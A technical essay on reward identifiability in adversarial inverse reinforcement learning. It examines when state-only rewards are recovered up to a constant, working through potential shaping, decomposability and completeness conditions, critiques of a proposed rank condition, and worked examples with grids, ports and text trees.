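Results in several publications contradict the theorem as worded. Gleave and Toyer prove that shaping r(s,a,s') preserves the soft-optimal policy under all transition dynamics. *Calculus on MDPs* makes the same point for policies without entropy, and *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) treats shaped rewards as equivalent "even under transfer to different environment dynamics". Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) still repeat the original wording of Theorem 5.2 in an appendix to *f-IRL*, which presents a method that learns rewards by matching how often the expert visits each state.

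A corrected version holds for any true reward, provided every state has at least two actions. A reward r' is disentangled from r for all dynamics if and only if there is one function Φ such that

r'(s,a,s') − r(s,a,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

for every conceivable transition. We already know that such a reward is disentangled. For the other direction, let D be the difference r' − r. If two rewards give the same policy under deterministic dynamics, D must equal γΦ(s') − Φ(s) on the transitions that can occur, for some Φ that might depend on the dynamics. When every action stays put, this gives D(s,a,s) = −(1 − γ)Φ(s), so D(s,a,s) is the same for all actions and determines Φ(s). Now let action b move the agent from s to another state y, where it remains, while the other actions at s still stay put. Staying determines Φ(s) and Φ(y) exactly as before, and the move gives D(s,b,y) = γΦ(y) − Φ(s). Since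 s, b and y were arbitrary, one potential accounts for every transition.

Definition 5.1 takes the true reward as given and varies only the dynamics, which distinguishes this claim from the similar converse of the shaping theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, reproduces the original theorem, in which an added reward that is not potential shaping changes the optimal policy for some dynamics T *and* some true reward r. When the true reward is fixed, positive rescaling would also leave a noiseless agent's optimal policy unchanged, so *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the converse only up to a positive rescaling and an added constant.

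If neither r nor r' depends on the next state, then under the corrected version Φ must be constant, and the rewards differ only by a constant. This holds when the true reward is r(s,a) and the learned reward is r'(s,a), as well as when both are state-only. So a reward does not need to be state-only to work under all dynamics. The reason to learn state-only rewards is that demonstrations from one environment are not enough to distinguish r(s,a) from its shaped versions, and allowing only state-only rewards removes some of the candidates.

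### When an added constant matters

Adding a constant c to the reward is equivalent to shaping it with the constant potential −c/(1 − γ), so it changes every policy's return by the same amount. Fu and colleagues rely on this when they say that constants do not change the optimal policy.

The argument assumes that the rewards continue forever. If an episode stops after n steps, the constant contributes only

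c + γc + … + γⁿ⁻¹c = c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ).

The constant is still harmless if n is the same for every policy. But if the agent can influence when the episode ends, a positive constant encourages it to continue and a negative one encourages it to stop.

Suppose the expert demonstrates in the original three-state environment, which has no exit, and the new environment adds a third action at S that ends the episode, with no reward afterwards. Under the true reward, the agent exits with probability 0.004. A learned reward that is lower by 1 everywhere fits the demonstrations equally well, but under it the agent exits with probability 0.54. If the learned reward is lower by 2 everywhere, the probability is 0.91.

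The constant would not change the expert's behavior if it also applied after the episode ended. If the exit leads to an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave, and c is added to the reward there at every step, then the value of every option shifts by c/(1 − γ) and the probability of leaving returns to 0.004. The usual convention gives the end of an episode a value of zero. A non-zero constant potential then breaks the rule that potentials must be zero in terminal states. With the end fixed at zero, the constant becomes part of the expert's preferences, and an observer can learn about it by watching the expert choose between stopping and carrying on.

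Gleave and Toyer note that AIRL cannot learn a reward for the absorbing state, because its training data leave that state out. Someone who uses an AIRL reward to train a robot whose episodes end when it falls must therefore set the constant some other way. If the constant is too low, the optimal policy may be to fall over early.

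## The decomposability condition

Demonstrations in the three-state environment leave the reward at S undetermined. Fu and colleagues exclude such environments with a condition on the dynamics (their Definition B.1). Two states are linked if some state can reach both of them in one step with positive probability. If x is linked with y and y with z, then x is also linked with z. The decomposability condition holds if all states are linked with one another.

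Gleave and Toyer warn that the definition can be counterintuitive. A link requires a common predecessor, so a direct move from one state to another does not link them. Suppose state S leads to both A and B, which each lead only to S. A and B are linked because they share S as a predecessor. But no state leads to both S and another state, so S is not linked to A or B, and the environment fails the condition.

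### What a link reveals

Suppose that the reward is state-only and the dynamics are deterministic, and that in state s one action leads to x and another to y. Their Q-values are r(s) + γV(x) and r(s) + γV(y). The immediate reward is the same for both, so it cancels from the ratio of choice probabilities:

λ log( π(a|s)/π(b|s) ) = γ(V(x) − V(y)).

An observer can therefore infer the difference in value between x and y from the expert's choices at s. These differences add up along a chain of links. If all states are linked, the observer can work out every value up to one shared constant, and then compute the reward from r(s) = V(s) + λ log π(a|s) − γV(s').

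To see this at work, add a third action at S, *wait*, which leaves the agent at S. Now S can reach A, B and S, so all three states are linked. With the rewards used before (0 at S, +1 at A, −1 at B), γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the soft Bellman equations give probabilities of 0.491 for going to A, 0.081 for going to B and 0.428 for waiting. An observer who sees only these frequencies can set V(S) = 0 and calculate

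- V(A) = log(0.491/0.428)/0.9 = 0.152
- V(B) = log(0.081/0.428)/0.9 = −1.848.

The reward at S is then 0 + log 0.491 − 0.9 × 0.152 = −0.848. A and B each have a single action, which has log-probability zero and leads to S, where the value is zero, so their rewards equal their values, 0.152 and −1.848. Adding 0.848 to all three rewards gives the true rewards, 0, +1 and −1. If the reward at S were 5, the expert would wait 97 per cent of the time, so the observer could tell the two cases apart.

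### The separation lemma

Fu and colleagues prove their theorem with a lemma about sums of functions. Suppose that all states are linked, and that four functions of the state satisfy

a(s) + b(s') = c(s) + d(s')

for every possible transition from s to s'. Then a and c differ by a constant, and so do b and d.

To prove this, we rearrange the equation to a(s) − c(s) = d(s') − b(s'). The left side depends only on s, so d − b has the same value at any two states with a common predecessor. Under the decomposability condition, chains of such pairs connect all states, so d − b equals a single number k everywhere. The process never stops, so every state has at least one successor, and therefore a − c equals k everywhere too.

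Fu and colleagues state the equation "for all s, s'". Read literally, this would make the links unnecessary, because one could fix s and vary s' over all the states. Gleave and Toyer require the equation only for transitions with positive probability, which is the version the theorem needs.

### Theorem 5.1 under deterministic dynamics

By Theorem 5.1, if the true reward r(s) is state-only, the dynamics satisfy the decomposability condition, and a state-only reward r'(s) produces the same policy, then r' is disentangled with respect to all dynamics. Fu and colleagues state the theorem for any dynamics that meet the condition. Gleave and Toyer restrict their version to deterministic dynamics, and the proof below requires that restriction.

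Two rewards with the same policy differ by averaged shaping. If each action has only one possible next state, the average is a single value, and

r'(s) + Φ(s) = r(s) + γΦ(s')

for every possible transition, where Φ is the difference between the two value functions. The lemma applies with a = r' + Φ, b = 0, c = r and d = γΦ. It gives γΦ = k, so the potential is constant if γ is positive, and r' − r = −(1 − γ)k/γ. The learned reward equals the true one plus a constant, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any dynamics in which rewards continue forever.

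Because both rewards depend only on the state, r'(s) − r(s) is the same for every action, so all successors of s must have the same potential. If the learned reward could also depend on the action, it could include the potential of that action's destination, and any potential would be allowed. The links between states extend the equality from the successors of one state to the whole environment. If γ = 0, the agent ignores future rewards and chooses actions uniformly under every state-only reward, so the reward cannot be recovered however the states are linked.

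### A check on the transition graph

For a finite environment, the condition is easy to test. The test starts with each state in its own group. For each state, it merges the groups of all the states that can follow it under any action. The condition holds if a single group remains. Kang describes the same test as a graph on the successor states, with an edge between any two that share a predecessor. The graph must be connected and contain every state.

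The test can be applied without knowing all of the dynamics. If the transitions in a log of behaviour merge all the states into one group, the environment passes, because further transitions can only merge groups. If several groups remain, either the environment fails or the log is too short to show that it passes.

Counting moves can quickly rule out some environments, where a move is a pair of a state and a possible successor. A state with m different successors can reduce the number of groups by at most m − 1, so going from |S| groups to one takes at least 2|S| − 1 distinct moves. The three-state loop has only four of the five moves it needs, and adding the wait action at S supplies the fifth.

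Suppose the test ends with more than one group. All possible successors of any state lie in the same group, since the test merged them. Let Φ be 1 inside one group C and 0 outside it. The current state then determines the potential of the next state, regardless of the action or chance, so γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) is a function of s alone. Adding it to r gives another state-only reward that produces the same policy. The added amount is γ − 1 or −1 for states in C and γ or 0 for the others, so it is negative only inside C and cannot be constant.

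The decomposability condition is therefore necessary for identifying state-only rewards up to a constant, under any dynamics. Theorem 5.1 shows that it is also sufficient when the dynamics are deterministic. When transitions are random, a reward can remain unidentified even if all states are linked, because the choice probabilities then depend only on differences between average values.

With deterministic dynamics, the number of groups also measures the ambiguity. The potential must be constant within each group but can take any value there, so m groups leave m free numbers, one of which is the harmless overall constant. The reward can change by

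γφ(group of the next state) − φ(group of the current state),

where φ assigns a number to each group. Behaviour thus determines the difference in reward between two states only if they belong to the same group and their successors also belong to the same group. A and B meet this requirement, so the difference of 2 between their rewards is identified, while the reward at S relative to theirs is not.

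The condition fails exactly when some feature varies between states, but neither the agent's action nor chance can affect its next value. When the condition fails, more than one group remains, and the group label is such a feature. Conversely, any such feature takes the same value at all successors of a state, so no chain of links can connect states where it differs. In the three-state loop, the feature is whether the agent is at S.

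### Start states and cycles

A state that no other state leads into always forms a group of its own. Suppose a ship starts every voyage in a dock it can never return to, and all its other states are linked. The learned reward for the dock can be any number, because the ship collects it exactly once whatever it does. The other rewards are still identified up to a constant. The dock's reward matters if the new environment has a route back to the dock, since a large learned reward there could make the ship keep returning.

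The reward is far less determined when the states form a cycle. If n states form a one-way ring and every action leads to the next state, each state has only one successor, so the test merges no states and leaves n separate groups. For γ below 1, the potentials can produce any change in the n rewards. Every state-only reward therefore explains the behaviour, as expected when the agent's actions have no consequences.

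Gleave and Toyer use the two-state version as an example and note that adding self-transitions makes it satisfy the condition. Fu and colleagues claim more generally that the condition holds after one adds a self-transition at every state of an ergodic environment, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. This is correct, because a state with moves to both itself and x is linked with x, so each ordinary move becomes a link. Fewer additions may be enough. On a ring of n states, self-transitions at n − 1 of them link all the states. The expert must demonstrate with the new actions available, since the choice between staying and moving reveals the values.

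### Grids

Suppose every action moves an agent one square up, down, left or right on a grid coloured like a chessboard. Gleave and Toyer observe that all successors of a square have the opposite colour. The current square therefore determines the next square's colour, whichever action the agent takes. Shared neighbours link squares of the same colour, but no link connects a white square to a black one.

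When there are two groups, the demonstrations leave a premium on one colour undetermined, in addition to the constant. An observer can compare rewards among white squares and among black squares. But adding 2 to the reward of every white square doesn't change the demonstrations, because the agent lands on white every second step whatever route it takes. Suppose the true reward is 1 on a black goal square and 0 elsewhere, and the learned reward includes this premium. In a new environment with a stay action, an agent maximizing the learned reward without an entropy bonus would stay on a white square for 2 per step instead of at the goal for 1.

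The two groups are linked if the training environment has a stay action, or if walking into a wall leaves the agent where it is. With such walls, a white square at the edge has both itself and its black neighbours as successors, and one such square is enough to link the two colours across the whole grid. In principle, the premium can be worked out from how often the expert walks into the wall at that square rather than moving to a neighbouring one. Two gridworlds with the same layout can therefore differ in whether the reward can be identified, depending on how the programmer handled the edges.

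If the agent can reverse every move in one step, the condition holds exactly when the map is connected and contains a closed route with an odd number of steps. Staying in place counts as a closed route of one step. The odd route makes it possible to travel between any two squares in an even number of steps, and squares two steps apart on such a path share the square between them as a neighbour. Adding diagonal moves to a chessboard grid therefore makes the condition hold, since two straight moves and a diagonal form a closed route of three steps.

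### Trees of histories

Kang remarks that deterministic systems with little branching routinely fail the condition, but systems with a lot of branching can fail it too. Suppose a writer produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, and each action deterministically appends a token. Each text can have thousands of successors but has only one predecessor, the same text without its last token, so two texts are linked only if they differ only in their last token. Different routes never lead to the same text, so chaining these links together doesn't connect any other texts.

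With two tokens, a and b, and texts of length two, the seven states are the empty text, a, b, aa, ab, ba and bb. They form four groups: the empty text alone, {a, b}, {aa, ab} and {ba, bb}. The expert makes a binary choice at three states, so its behaviour provides three numbers to determine seven rewards. These numbers fix the discounted total reward of each complete text up to a shared constant, but not how that total is divided among the steps. They identify only two differences between individual rewards, the one between aa and ab and the one between ba and bb.

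Suppose the writer avoids texts that begin with b. With γ = 0.9, a reward of −0.9 at b and a reward of −1 at both ba and bb explain this equally well, because the later penalty is discounted by one more step. If a new environment lets the writer stop after one token, a writer with the first reward still avoids b, but a writer with the second has no reason to.

The state-only assumption also loses its force on a tree. The last token is part of the state, so a state-only reward can depend on the last action. For example, give each text the reward

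r'(text followed by a) = (λ/γ) log π(a|text),

with zero for the empty text. The value of each state is then equal to its own reward, because the exponentials of the discounted successor values, each divided by λ, are the old choice probabilities and add up to one. The writer reproduces the expert's choices exactly. This reward is state-only, but it contains the expert's planning for the old environment, much as the soft advantage does.

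Any environment becomes a tree if its state records the full history. To obtain links, the state must omit some of that history so that different histories can lead to the same state. In a writing task, for example, the state might include only the topic and the last sentence. This is valid only if neither the reward nor the dynamics depend on the omitted information.

### A proposed rank condition

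In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) propose replacing the decomposability condition with the requirement that the matrix P − I has rank |S| − 1. Here |S| is the number of states, I is the identity matrix, and each entry of P is the probability of moving from one state to another under the expert's policy. They acknowledge that nobody can test this requirement when the dynamics are unknown, but consider it easy to satisfy in practice because real data rarely show exact linear relationships.

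The three-state loop is a counterexample. Without the wait action, the rows of P are (0, 0.858, 0.142) for S and (1, 0, 0) for both A and B. P − I has rank 2, as required, yet the reward at S is completely undetermined. This remains true as γ approaches 1, the limit in which the argument is made.

Averaging over actions is the error in the proof. The equation r'(s) − r(s) = γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) must hold for each action separately, and comparing the equations for different actions shows that linked states must share a potential. Averaging leaves only one equation per state. For any γ below 1, these equations have a solution Φ whatever the difference between r' and r, so they don't rule out any r'. Zhang and colleagues draw their conclusion from the equations with r' − r set to zero, which assumes what they want to prove.

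They also present a matrix intended to show that the decomposability condition is too weak. In their example, two of three states lead only to themselves, and the third leads to each state with probability 1/3. All states are linked, but P − I has rank 1. However, if the third state has three deterministic actions that the expert takes equally often, Theorem 5.1 applies and the reward is identified up to a constant. Their objection would succeed if a single random action produced the three outcomes, because the expert would then have no choice of action. P is the same in both cases, so we cannot tell them apart from P alone.

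Noise in the data does not make the decomposability condition easier to satisfy either. Measurement errors can hide that a grid alternates between two colours, but they do not let the expert choose which colour to move to next.

### Do standard benchmarks satisfy it?

Fu and colleagues say that "any of the environments used in our experiments" can satisfy the condition, but they don't show a check. Those environments include simulated robots, such as a four-legged "ant", as well as the small random decision processes and the maze. Ni and colleagues call the condition mild and make the same claim for their own tasks, five environments from the physics simulator MuJoCo, also without showing a check. Gleave and Toyer call the condition strong and report that they could not determine whether standard benchmarks such as MuJoCo tasks or Atari games satisfy it.

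The small random processes are the easiest case. If their transition matrices have no zero entries, every state can reach every other in one step, so all states are linked. But because their transitions are random, links alone do not guarantee identification.

Physical simulations are harder to judge, because their states usually include velocities. Consider a cart on a track with position q and velocity v. In each step its position becomes q + v, and the driver chooses a force that changes v. The next position is already settled when the driver acts, so only states with the same position can be linked, however many forces are available. The demonstrations leave the reward open to any change of the form

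γφ(q + v) − φ(q),

which is state-only because the velocity is part of the state. For φ(q) = q and γ = 0.9, the change is 0.9v − 0.1q. It rewards moving to the right and penalises being there, and the two effects cancel over time apart from a term that depends on the starting position. On a treadmill, where speed no longer changes the position, an agent with this added reward would have a reason to run that the original driver did not have.

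A more realistic force acts throughout the step, so it also affects the next position. For a cart of unit mass and a step of unit length, the new position is q + v + u/2 and the new velocity is v + u, where u is the force. The new position minus half the new velocity is q + v/2, which does not depend on u, so the condition still fails, with this combination in place of the position. The condition also fails in every linear system with fewer controls than state variables, because the successors of a state differ only in the directions that the controls can push.

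The cart does not show that the ant and the other walking robots fail the condition, because they are not linear and their contacts with the ground could create links that free motion lacks. It does show that a wide choice of actions is no evidence that an environment passes, and that a claim about a simulator needs an argument about that simulator. An Atari game can fail for a simpler reason if its state includes a frame counter that advances by one at each step. States with different counts are then never linked, and a reward that depends only on the count can be added without changing the demonstrated behaviour.

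Restricting the class of rewards can make up for missing links. If both the true and the learned reward of the cart depend only on its position, then at each position q, γφ(q + v) − φ(q) must be the same for every velocity v. If the cart can have any velocity at each position, φ must be constant, so the reward is identified up to a constant even though the decomposability condition fails. The condition is necessary only when the reward may be any function of the full state. If the driver is known to care only about position, a weaker condition on the dynamics is enough.

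## Random transitions and the exact condition for state-only rewards

Theorem 5.1 can fail when transitions are random, although Fu and colleagues state it for any dynamics in which all states are linked.

Their proof starts correctly. If two state-only rewards r and r' produce the same policy, there is a potential Φ for which

r'(s) − r(s) = γE[Φ(s') | s,a] − Φ(s)

for every state s and every action a. The left side does not depend on the action, so the expected potential of the next state must be the same for all actions available in s. Fu and colleagues conclude that "all successor states from s must have the same potential". When dynamics are deterministic, each expectation is the potential of a single state, and the conclusion follows. When transitions are random, two actions can have the same average potential although the individual successors differ, just as a sure payment of 1 has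 the same average as a coin toss between 0 and 2. The separation lemma does not help here, because it needs one equation for every possible transition and random dynamics supply only one for every action.

### Two environments with all states linked

The simplest counterexample has two states, X and Y, and any number of actions. Every action leads to X or Y with probability 1/2 each. X can reach both states in one step, so they are linked and the decomposability condition holds. But the agent's choice doesn't affect where it goes, so the expert chooses actions uniformly whatever r(X) and r(Y) are, and an observer cannot tell which state it prefers. In a new environment where the agent can choose its next state, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, an expert whose reward is 1 at Y and 0 at X goes to Y with probability 0.71. If the learned reward swaps these two values, the agent goes to Y with probability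 0.29.

Unlike the previous environment, the next one offers a real choice. From any of three ports, a captain can either drift (action a), which leads to port 1 or port 3 with probability 1/2 each, or sail (action b), which always leads to port 2. The captain can reach all three ports from any port in one step, so all states are linked. If we add 0, 1 and 2 to the rewards at ports 1, 2 and 3 respectively, drifting gains an average of (0 + 2)/2 = 1 at the next port and sailing gains exactly 1, so the captain's choices do not change.

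For γ = 0.9, the potential that produces this change is Φ = (−9, −10, −11). Its expected next value is −10 under both actions, so γ(−10) − Φ(s) equals 0, 1 and 2 at the three ports.

Rewards that explain the same demonstrations can lead to different behavior when the dynamics change. If the true rewards are (2, 1, 0), the captain drifts half the time, because the average of 2 and 0 is 1. Adding (0, 1, 2) once gives (2, 2, 2), which makes the captain indifferent to where the ship is. Adding it twice gives (2, 3, 4), which reverses the captain's preferences among the ports. All three rewards explain the demonstrations perfectly. But if a new engine makes action a lead to port 1 with certainty, the captain chooses a with probability 0.71 under the true rewards, 0.50 under the equal rewards, and 0.29 under the reversed ones.

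A stricter definition of linked states would not fix the theorem. Even if the definition required two different actions to reach the two states, so that chance alone never created a link, ports 1 and 2 would still be linked, because drifting can reach one and sailing reaches the other. Ports 2 and 3 would also still be linked.

### The completeness condition

The exact condition follows from the equation at the start of the proof. Let the number of states |S| be finite and let γ lie strictly between 0 and 1. For each state s and each pair of actions a and b, take the vector

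T(·|s,a) − T(·|s,b),

which lists how much more likely each next state is under a than under b. The two actions have the same expected potential exactly when the entries of this vector, multiplied by the potentials of the corresponding states, add up to zero. A constant potential always passes, because the entries of each vector add up to zero. For the same reason the vectors can span at most |S| − 1 dimensions.

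The completeness condition requires these vectors, taken over all states and pairs of actions, to span |S| − 1 dimensions. A state-only reward is identified up to a constant if and only if this condition holds.

Suppose first that the vectors span |S| − 1 dimensions. Then the potentials that pass every comparison form a one-dimensional space, which contains only the constants. A constant potential changes the reward only by a constant, so the reward is identified up to a constant.

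Now suppose the vectors span fewer dimensions. Then some non-constant Φ has the same expected next value under every action in each state, so γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) depends only on the state. Adding this term to r gives another state-only reward with the same policy. The added term is not constant. To see this, let M and m be the largest and smallest values of Φ. Where Φ = M, the term is at most γM − M = −(1 − γ)M. Where Φ = m, it is at least −(1 − γ)m, which is greater because M > m.

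If the vectors span d dimensions, behaviour leaves |S| − d numbers in the reward undetermined, including the harmless constant. In the coin-toss environment every vector is zero, so both rewards are undetermined. In the port environment every vector is a multiple of (½, −1, ½), so d = 1 and two numbers are undetermined. We can learn from behaviour there only how the average of r(1) and r(3) compares with r(2).

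Under deterministic dynamics, each vector has a 1 at one successor of s, a −1 at another, and zeros elsewhere, so these two linked states must have equal potentials. A potential passes all the comparisons exactly when it is constant within each group of linked states. With m groups, the potential therefore has m free values, and the vectors span |S| − m dimensions. The completeness condition then reduces to the decomposability condition, and the graph check is enough. With random transitions, every vector still compares states within a single group, so the completeness condition can hold only if all states are linked, but the port environment shows that it can fail even then.

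### A change at one port

In the port environment, the captain has the same two options everywhere, so every port gives the same comparison. Suppose a tide at port 3 makes drifting lead to port 1 with probability 0.8 and back to port 3 with probability 0.2. The new comparison, (0.8, −1, 0.2), is not a multiple of the old one, so the two comparisons span two dimensions and the reward is identified.

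With true rewards (2, 1, 0), γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the soft Bellman equations give a probability of drifting of 0.5308 at ports 1 and 2 and 0.6432 at port 3. An observer who knows these frequencies and the dynamics can take the log-odds of drifting and divide by 0.9, which gives two equations:

- 0.5V(1) + 0.5V(3) − V(2) = 0.137
- 0.8V(1) + 0.2V(3) − V(2) = 0.655.

Subtracting the first from the second gives 0.3(V(1) − V(3)) = 0.518, so the values of ports 1 and 3 differ by 1.726. Setting V(2) to zero gives V(1) = 1.000 and V(3) = −0.726. The reward at each port is V(s) + log π(b|s) − 0.9V(2), which gives 0.243, −0.757 and −1.757. Adding 1.757 to all three gives the true rewards, 2, 1 and 0.

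The recovery depends on the factor 0.3. If the tide raised the probability only from 0.50 to 0.51, the factor would be 0.01, and any error in the difference between the two log-odds would be magnified thirty times as much, even though the completeness condition would still hold. Cao and colleagues note more generally that the stability of such results depends on how well conditioned the linear equations are.

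### Noise that matters and noise that does not

Random transitions often do not affect whether the reward can be identified. Suppose an agent in a gridworld makes its chosen move with probability 0.8 and otherwise moves in some way that does not depend on the choice. The part that does not depend on the choice cancels when we subtract one action's transition probabilities from another's, so each difference vector is 0.8 times the one in the noiseless grid. The vectors span the same space as before, so the same rewards can be identified.

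But this also means that links created by the noise do not help determine the reward. On the chessboard grid, for example, the demonstrations do not determine how much extra reward white squares carry. Suppose the agent's wheels now jam one time in five, whichever direction it chooses, leaving it in place. Each square can then be followed by itself or by its neighbours, so white and black squares become linked and the decomposability condition holds. But the extra reward for white squares remains undetermined, because the agent still cannot influence the colour of its next square, which changes with probability 0.8 whatever it does.

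In a deterministic environment that fails the completeness condition, the agent cannot affect the next value of some feature of the state. With random transitions, the condition fails exactly when some numerical feature varies between states but its expected next value never depends on the action. The port number is such a feature in the port environment, since the expected number of the next port is 2 whether the captain drifts or sails.

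### Cao and colleagues on action-independent rewards

Cao and colleagues reached the exact condition in 2021, in the part of their paper on what they call action-independent rewards. They fix one reference action and form, for each other action, the matrix of differences between its transition probabilities and those of the reference. Their Corollary 3 states that the reward is identified up to a constant if and only if constant vectors are the only ones that all these matrices send to zero. This is the completeness condition in another form, because the difference between any two actions is the difference between their comparisons with the reference. (They allow γ = 0, which has to be excluded here as in Theorem 5.1.)

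They note that Fu and colleagues do not state exactly what role the choice of actions plays, and that on some readings the decomposability condition is too weak. Their own counterexample has a single action that can lead from any state to any other. All states are linked, but because the agent has no alternatives, watching it tells an observer nothing about its reward. The coin-toss environment is the same example, except that it has several actions with identical effects.

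Corollary 4 in the same paper describes a class of random environments in which the decomposability condition is still sufficient. It requires every state to have as many actions with linearly independent next-state probabilities as it has possible successors. Suppose a state has four successors and four such actions. The differences between these actions' next-state probabilities span the three-dimensional space of vectors on the four successors whose entries sum to zero. Four deterministic actions, one leading to each successor, would span the same space, so the environment can be treated as deterministic for the purpose of identification.

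This requirement is easy to check one state at a time, but the reward can still be identifiable in an environment that fails it. For example, with the tide at port 3, ports 1 and 2 fail the requirement because each has three possible successors and only two actions, but the missing comparison comes from port 3.

Another of their results, Theorem 5, makes the state-only assumption partly testable. If the true reward is state-only, there must be values V that satisfy

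λ log( π(a|s)/π(b|s) ) = γ Σ ( T(s'|s,a) − T(s'|s,b) ) V(s')

for every state and pair of actions, where the sum runs over next states. Cao and colleagues prove the converse too: if some V solves the system, a state-only reward explains the behaviour. There are usually more equations than unknowns, so most policies have no solution. An expert who chooses one action 60 per cent of the time in the coin-toss environment cannot have a state-only reward. In a deterministic environment, if two states both offer a choice between the same two destinations, the expert must choose between them with the same odds in both.

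The policy supplies |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers, and under the completeness condition a state-only reward can account for |S| − 1 of them. That leaves |S|(|A| − 2) + 1 restrictions that the data could violate. The port environment with the tide has one restriction, which is that the captain must drift equally often at ports 1 and 2, where the options are identical. An environment with 16 states and 4 actions has 33.

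Passing the test does not prove that the expert's reward is state-only, although failing it rules that out. Suppose the true reward is r(s) + γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s), where the expectation depends on the action. This reward produces the same policy as r(s), so the equations have a solution and the observer recovers r(s) instead of the true reward. If no exact solution exists, Cao and colleagues suggest using the least-squares solution for V, which in a certain sense makes the resulting reward depend on the action as little as possible.

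### Kang's formulation

In his lecture note, Kang states the condition without matrices. State-only rewards are identified up to a constant if and only if constants are the only potentials for which Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s')|s,a] depends on the state alone. Since Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action, this again requires that only constants have the same expected next value under every action. Kang calls this a completeness condition on the transition probabilities, a term from statistics, where a family of distributions is complete if only the zero function has mean zero under all of them.

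He adds that it is not enough for the next-state distribution to depend on the action, because two different distributions can give a non-constant function the same average. His note has no numerical example, but the port environment closely fits this description. Drifting and sailing never lead to the same port, yet both give the same average port number.

Kang's version is less convenient for computation than Cao and colleagues' version, but it also covers continuous states, where one cannot count dimensions. In the earlier cart example, the next position q + v is fixed before the driver chooses a force. If a normally distributed gust also shifts the position, any position can follow any other. But the force still has no effect on the next position, so the average of φ(q + v + gust) is the same for every force, and the demonstrations still leave a function of position undetermined.

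### The rank condition of Zhang and colleagues

Checking the completeness condition requires the transition probabilities of each action, which may be hard to estimate in a large environment. Zhang and colleagues proposed a rank condition that does not need them in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and developed it in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Several studies had found that rewards learned by AIRL transferred poorly, and some attributed this to the decomposability condition, which the second paper describes as unintuitive and difficult to verify. The paper replaces that condition with one on the rank of a single matrix, then examines how often the new condition would hold if the transition probabilities were unknown. If it almost always holds, the dynamics would not explain the poor transfer, and researchers could look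 for the cause in the training algorithms.

The condition is that P − I has rank |S| − 1, where P averages the transition probabilities over the expert's actions:

P(s'|s) = Σₐ π(a|s) T(s'|s,a).

An observer could estimate P by counting state transitions in the demonstrations, without recording actions. The second paper derives the condition from the rank of γP − I as γ approaches 1 and describes it as necessary and sufficient.

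Both counterexamples satisfy the rank requirement. In the coin-toss environment, every entry of P is 1/2, so the rows of P − I are (−½, ½) and (½, −½). The rank is 1, as required, although both rewards are free. In the port environment, if the captain drifts with probability p, every row of P is (p/2, 1 − p, p/2). A vector X satisfies PX = X only if each of its entries equals the same weighted average, so X must be constant and P − I has rank 2, as required, for any p. The table compares the conditions in these environments and three others. The hub is the deterministic version of the earlier three-state example, in which the agent can never leave two of the states.

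| Environment | All states linked? | Dimensions spanned / needed | Rank of P − I / needed | Reward identified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | yes | 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 | no |
| Ports | yes | 1 / 2 | 2 / 2 | no |
| Ports with a tide at port 3 | yes | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | yes |
| Three-state loop | no | 1 / 2 | 2 / 2 | no |
| Hub | yes | 2 / 2 | 1 / 2 | yes |

The rank condition is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary. For any transition matrix P, the rank of P − I is |S| minus the number of separate sets of states in which the agent can be trapped forever. The condition holds if there is only one such set, and in particular whenever the expert can eventually get from any state to any other. It depends only on where the agent ends up and involves no comparison between actions, so it can hold even when the agent has no choice, as in a one-way ring.

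### Discounts below 1

The limit in the theorem causes a further problem. Multiplying a vector by γP gives averages of its entries, scaled down by γ, so the largest absolute value shrinks by at least that factor. For γ below 1, γPX = X therefore holds only if X is zero, and γP − I has rank |S| in every environment. The rank stays at |S| as γ rises toward 1, rather than approaching |S| − 1, and drops only at γ = 1, where discounted values generally cease to exist.

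In the port environment, the potential that adds (0, 1, 2) to the rewards is (−9, −10, −11) when γ = 0.9, (−99, −100, −101) when γ = 0.99, and (−999, −1000, −1001) when γ = 0.999. The gaps between its entries stay at 1, and so does the error in the learned reward from one port to the next. The limit can still look convincing because the potential becomes almost constant relative to its size.

The argument also fails if γ is set to 1 in the averaged equations. They become (P − I)Φ = r' − r, and the reward differences that some potential Φ can produce form a space whose dimension is the rank of P − I. A higher rank therefore means that a larger set of wrong rewards can satisfy the equations, but identification requires ruling those rewards out.

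### The random-matrix argument

To show that the condition usually holds, Zhang and colleagues treat P as random. Each row comes from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which makes all possible lists of next-state probabilities equally likely. One can generate such a row by drawing |S| independent exponential variables with mean 1 and dividing each by their sum. The question is what happens to the singular values of P − I as the number of states grows. (Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches vectors in different directions, and the rank is the number of them that are not zero.)

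Each entry of P is 1/|S| plus a random deviation. The constant parts form a matrix of rank 1, and the deviations form a matrix whose singular values shrink towards zero as |S| grows. P − I is therefore close to −I plus a matrix of rank 1, so nearly all its singular values should be close to 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that one singular value is exactly zero and that, with high probability, the others differ from 1 by at most order |S|^(−1/4). They extend the result to environments with a few obstacles by setting some entries of P to zero. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states agree with the theory, although the singular values move further from 1 as the barriers in a simulated maze become wider.

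The mathematics supports their claim that the rank condition usually holds. If all the entries of P are positive, the agent can reach any state from any other and the rank must be |S| − 1. Proving this doesn't require random-matrix theory, but the theory also shows that the non-zero singular values are far from zero, which would make the condition robust to small errors.

That robustness depends on the prior. A row from the flat Dirichlet distribution spreads its probability over the whole environment, so the agent can jump almost anywhere in one step. In real mazes and robots, each step leads to a nearby state. On a 30-by-30 grid of 900 squares that wraps around at the edges, with an expert who moves in the four directions equally often, P − I has rank 899, but its smallest non-zero singular value is about 0.011. The squares also alternate between two colours, so the premium on white is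 undetermined even though the rank condition holds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory allows only limited prior information about the dynamics, and leave richer priors to future work.

The more basic difficulty is that a random P contains no information about the alternatives the expert turned down. If every action follows the same P, drawn from the prior, the singular values still behave as the theorem predicts, but the demonstrations contain no information about the reward.

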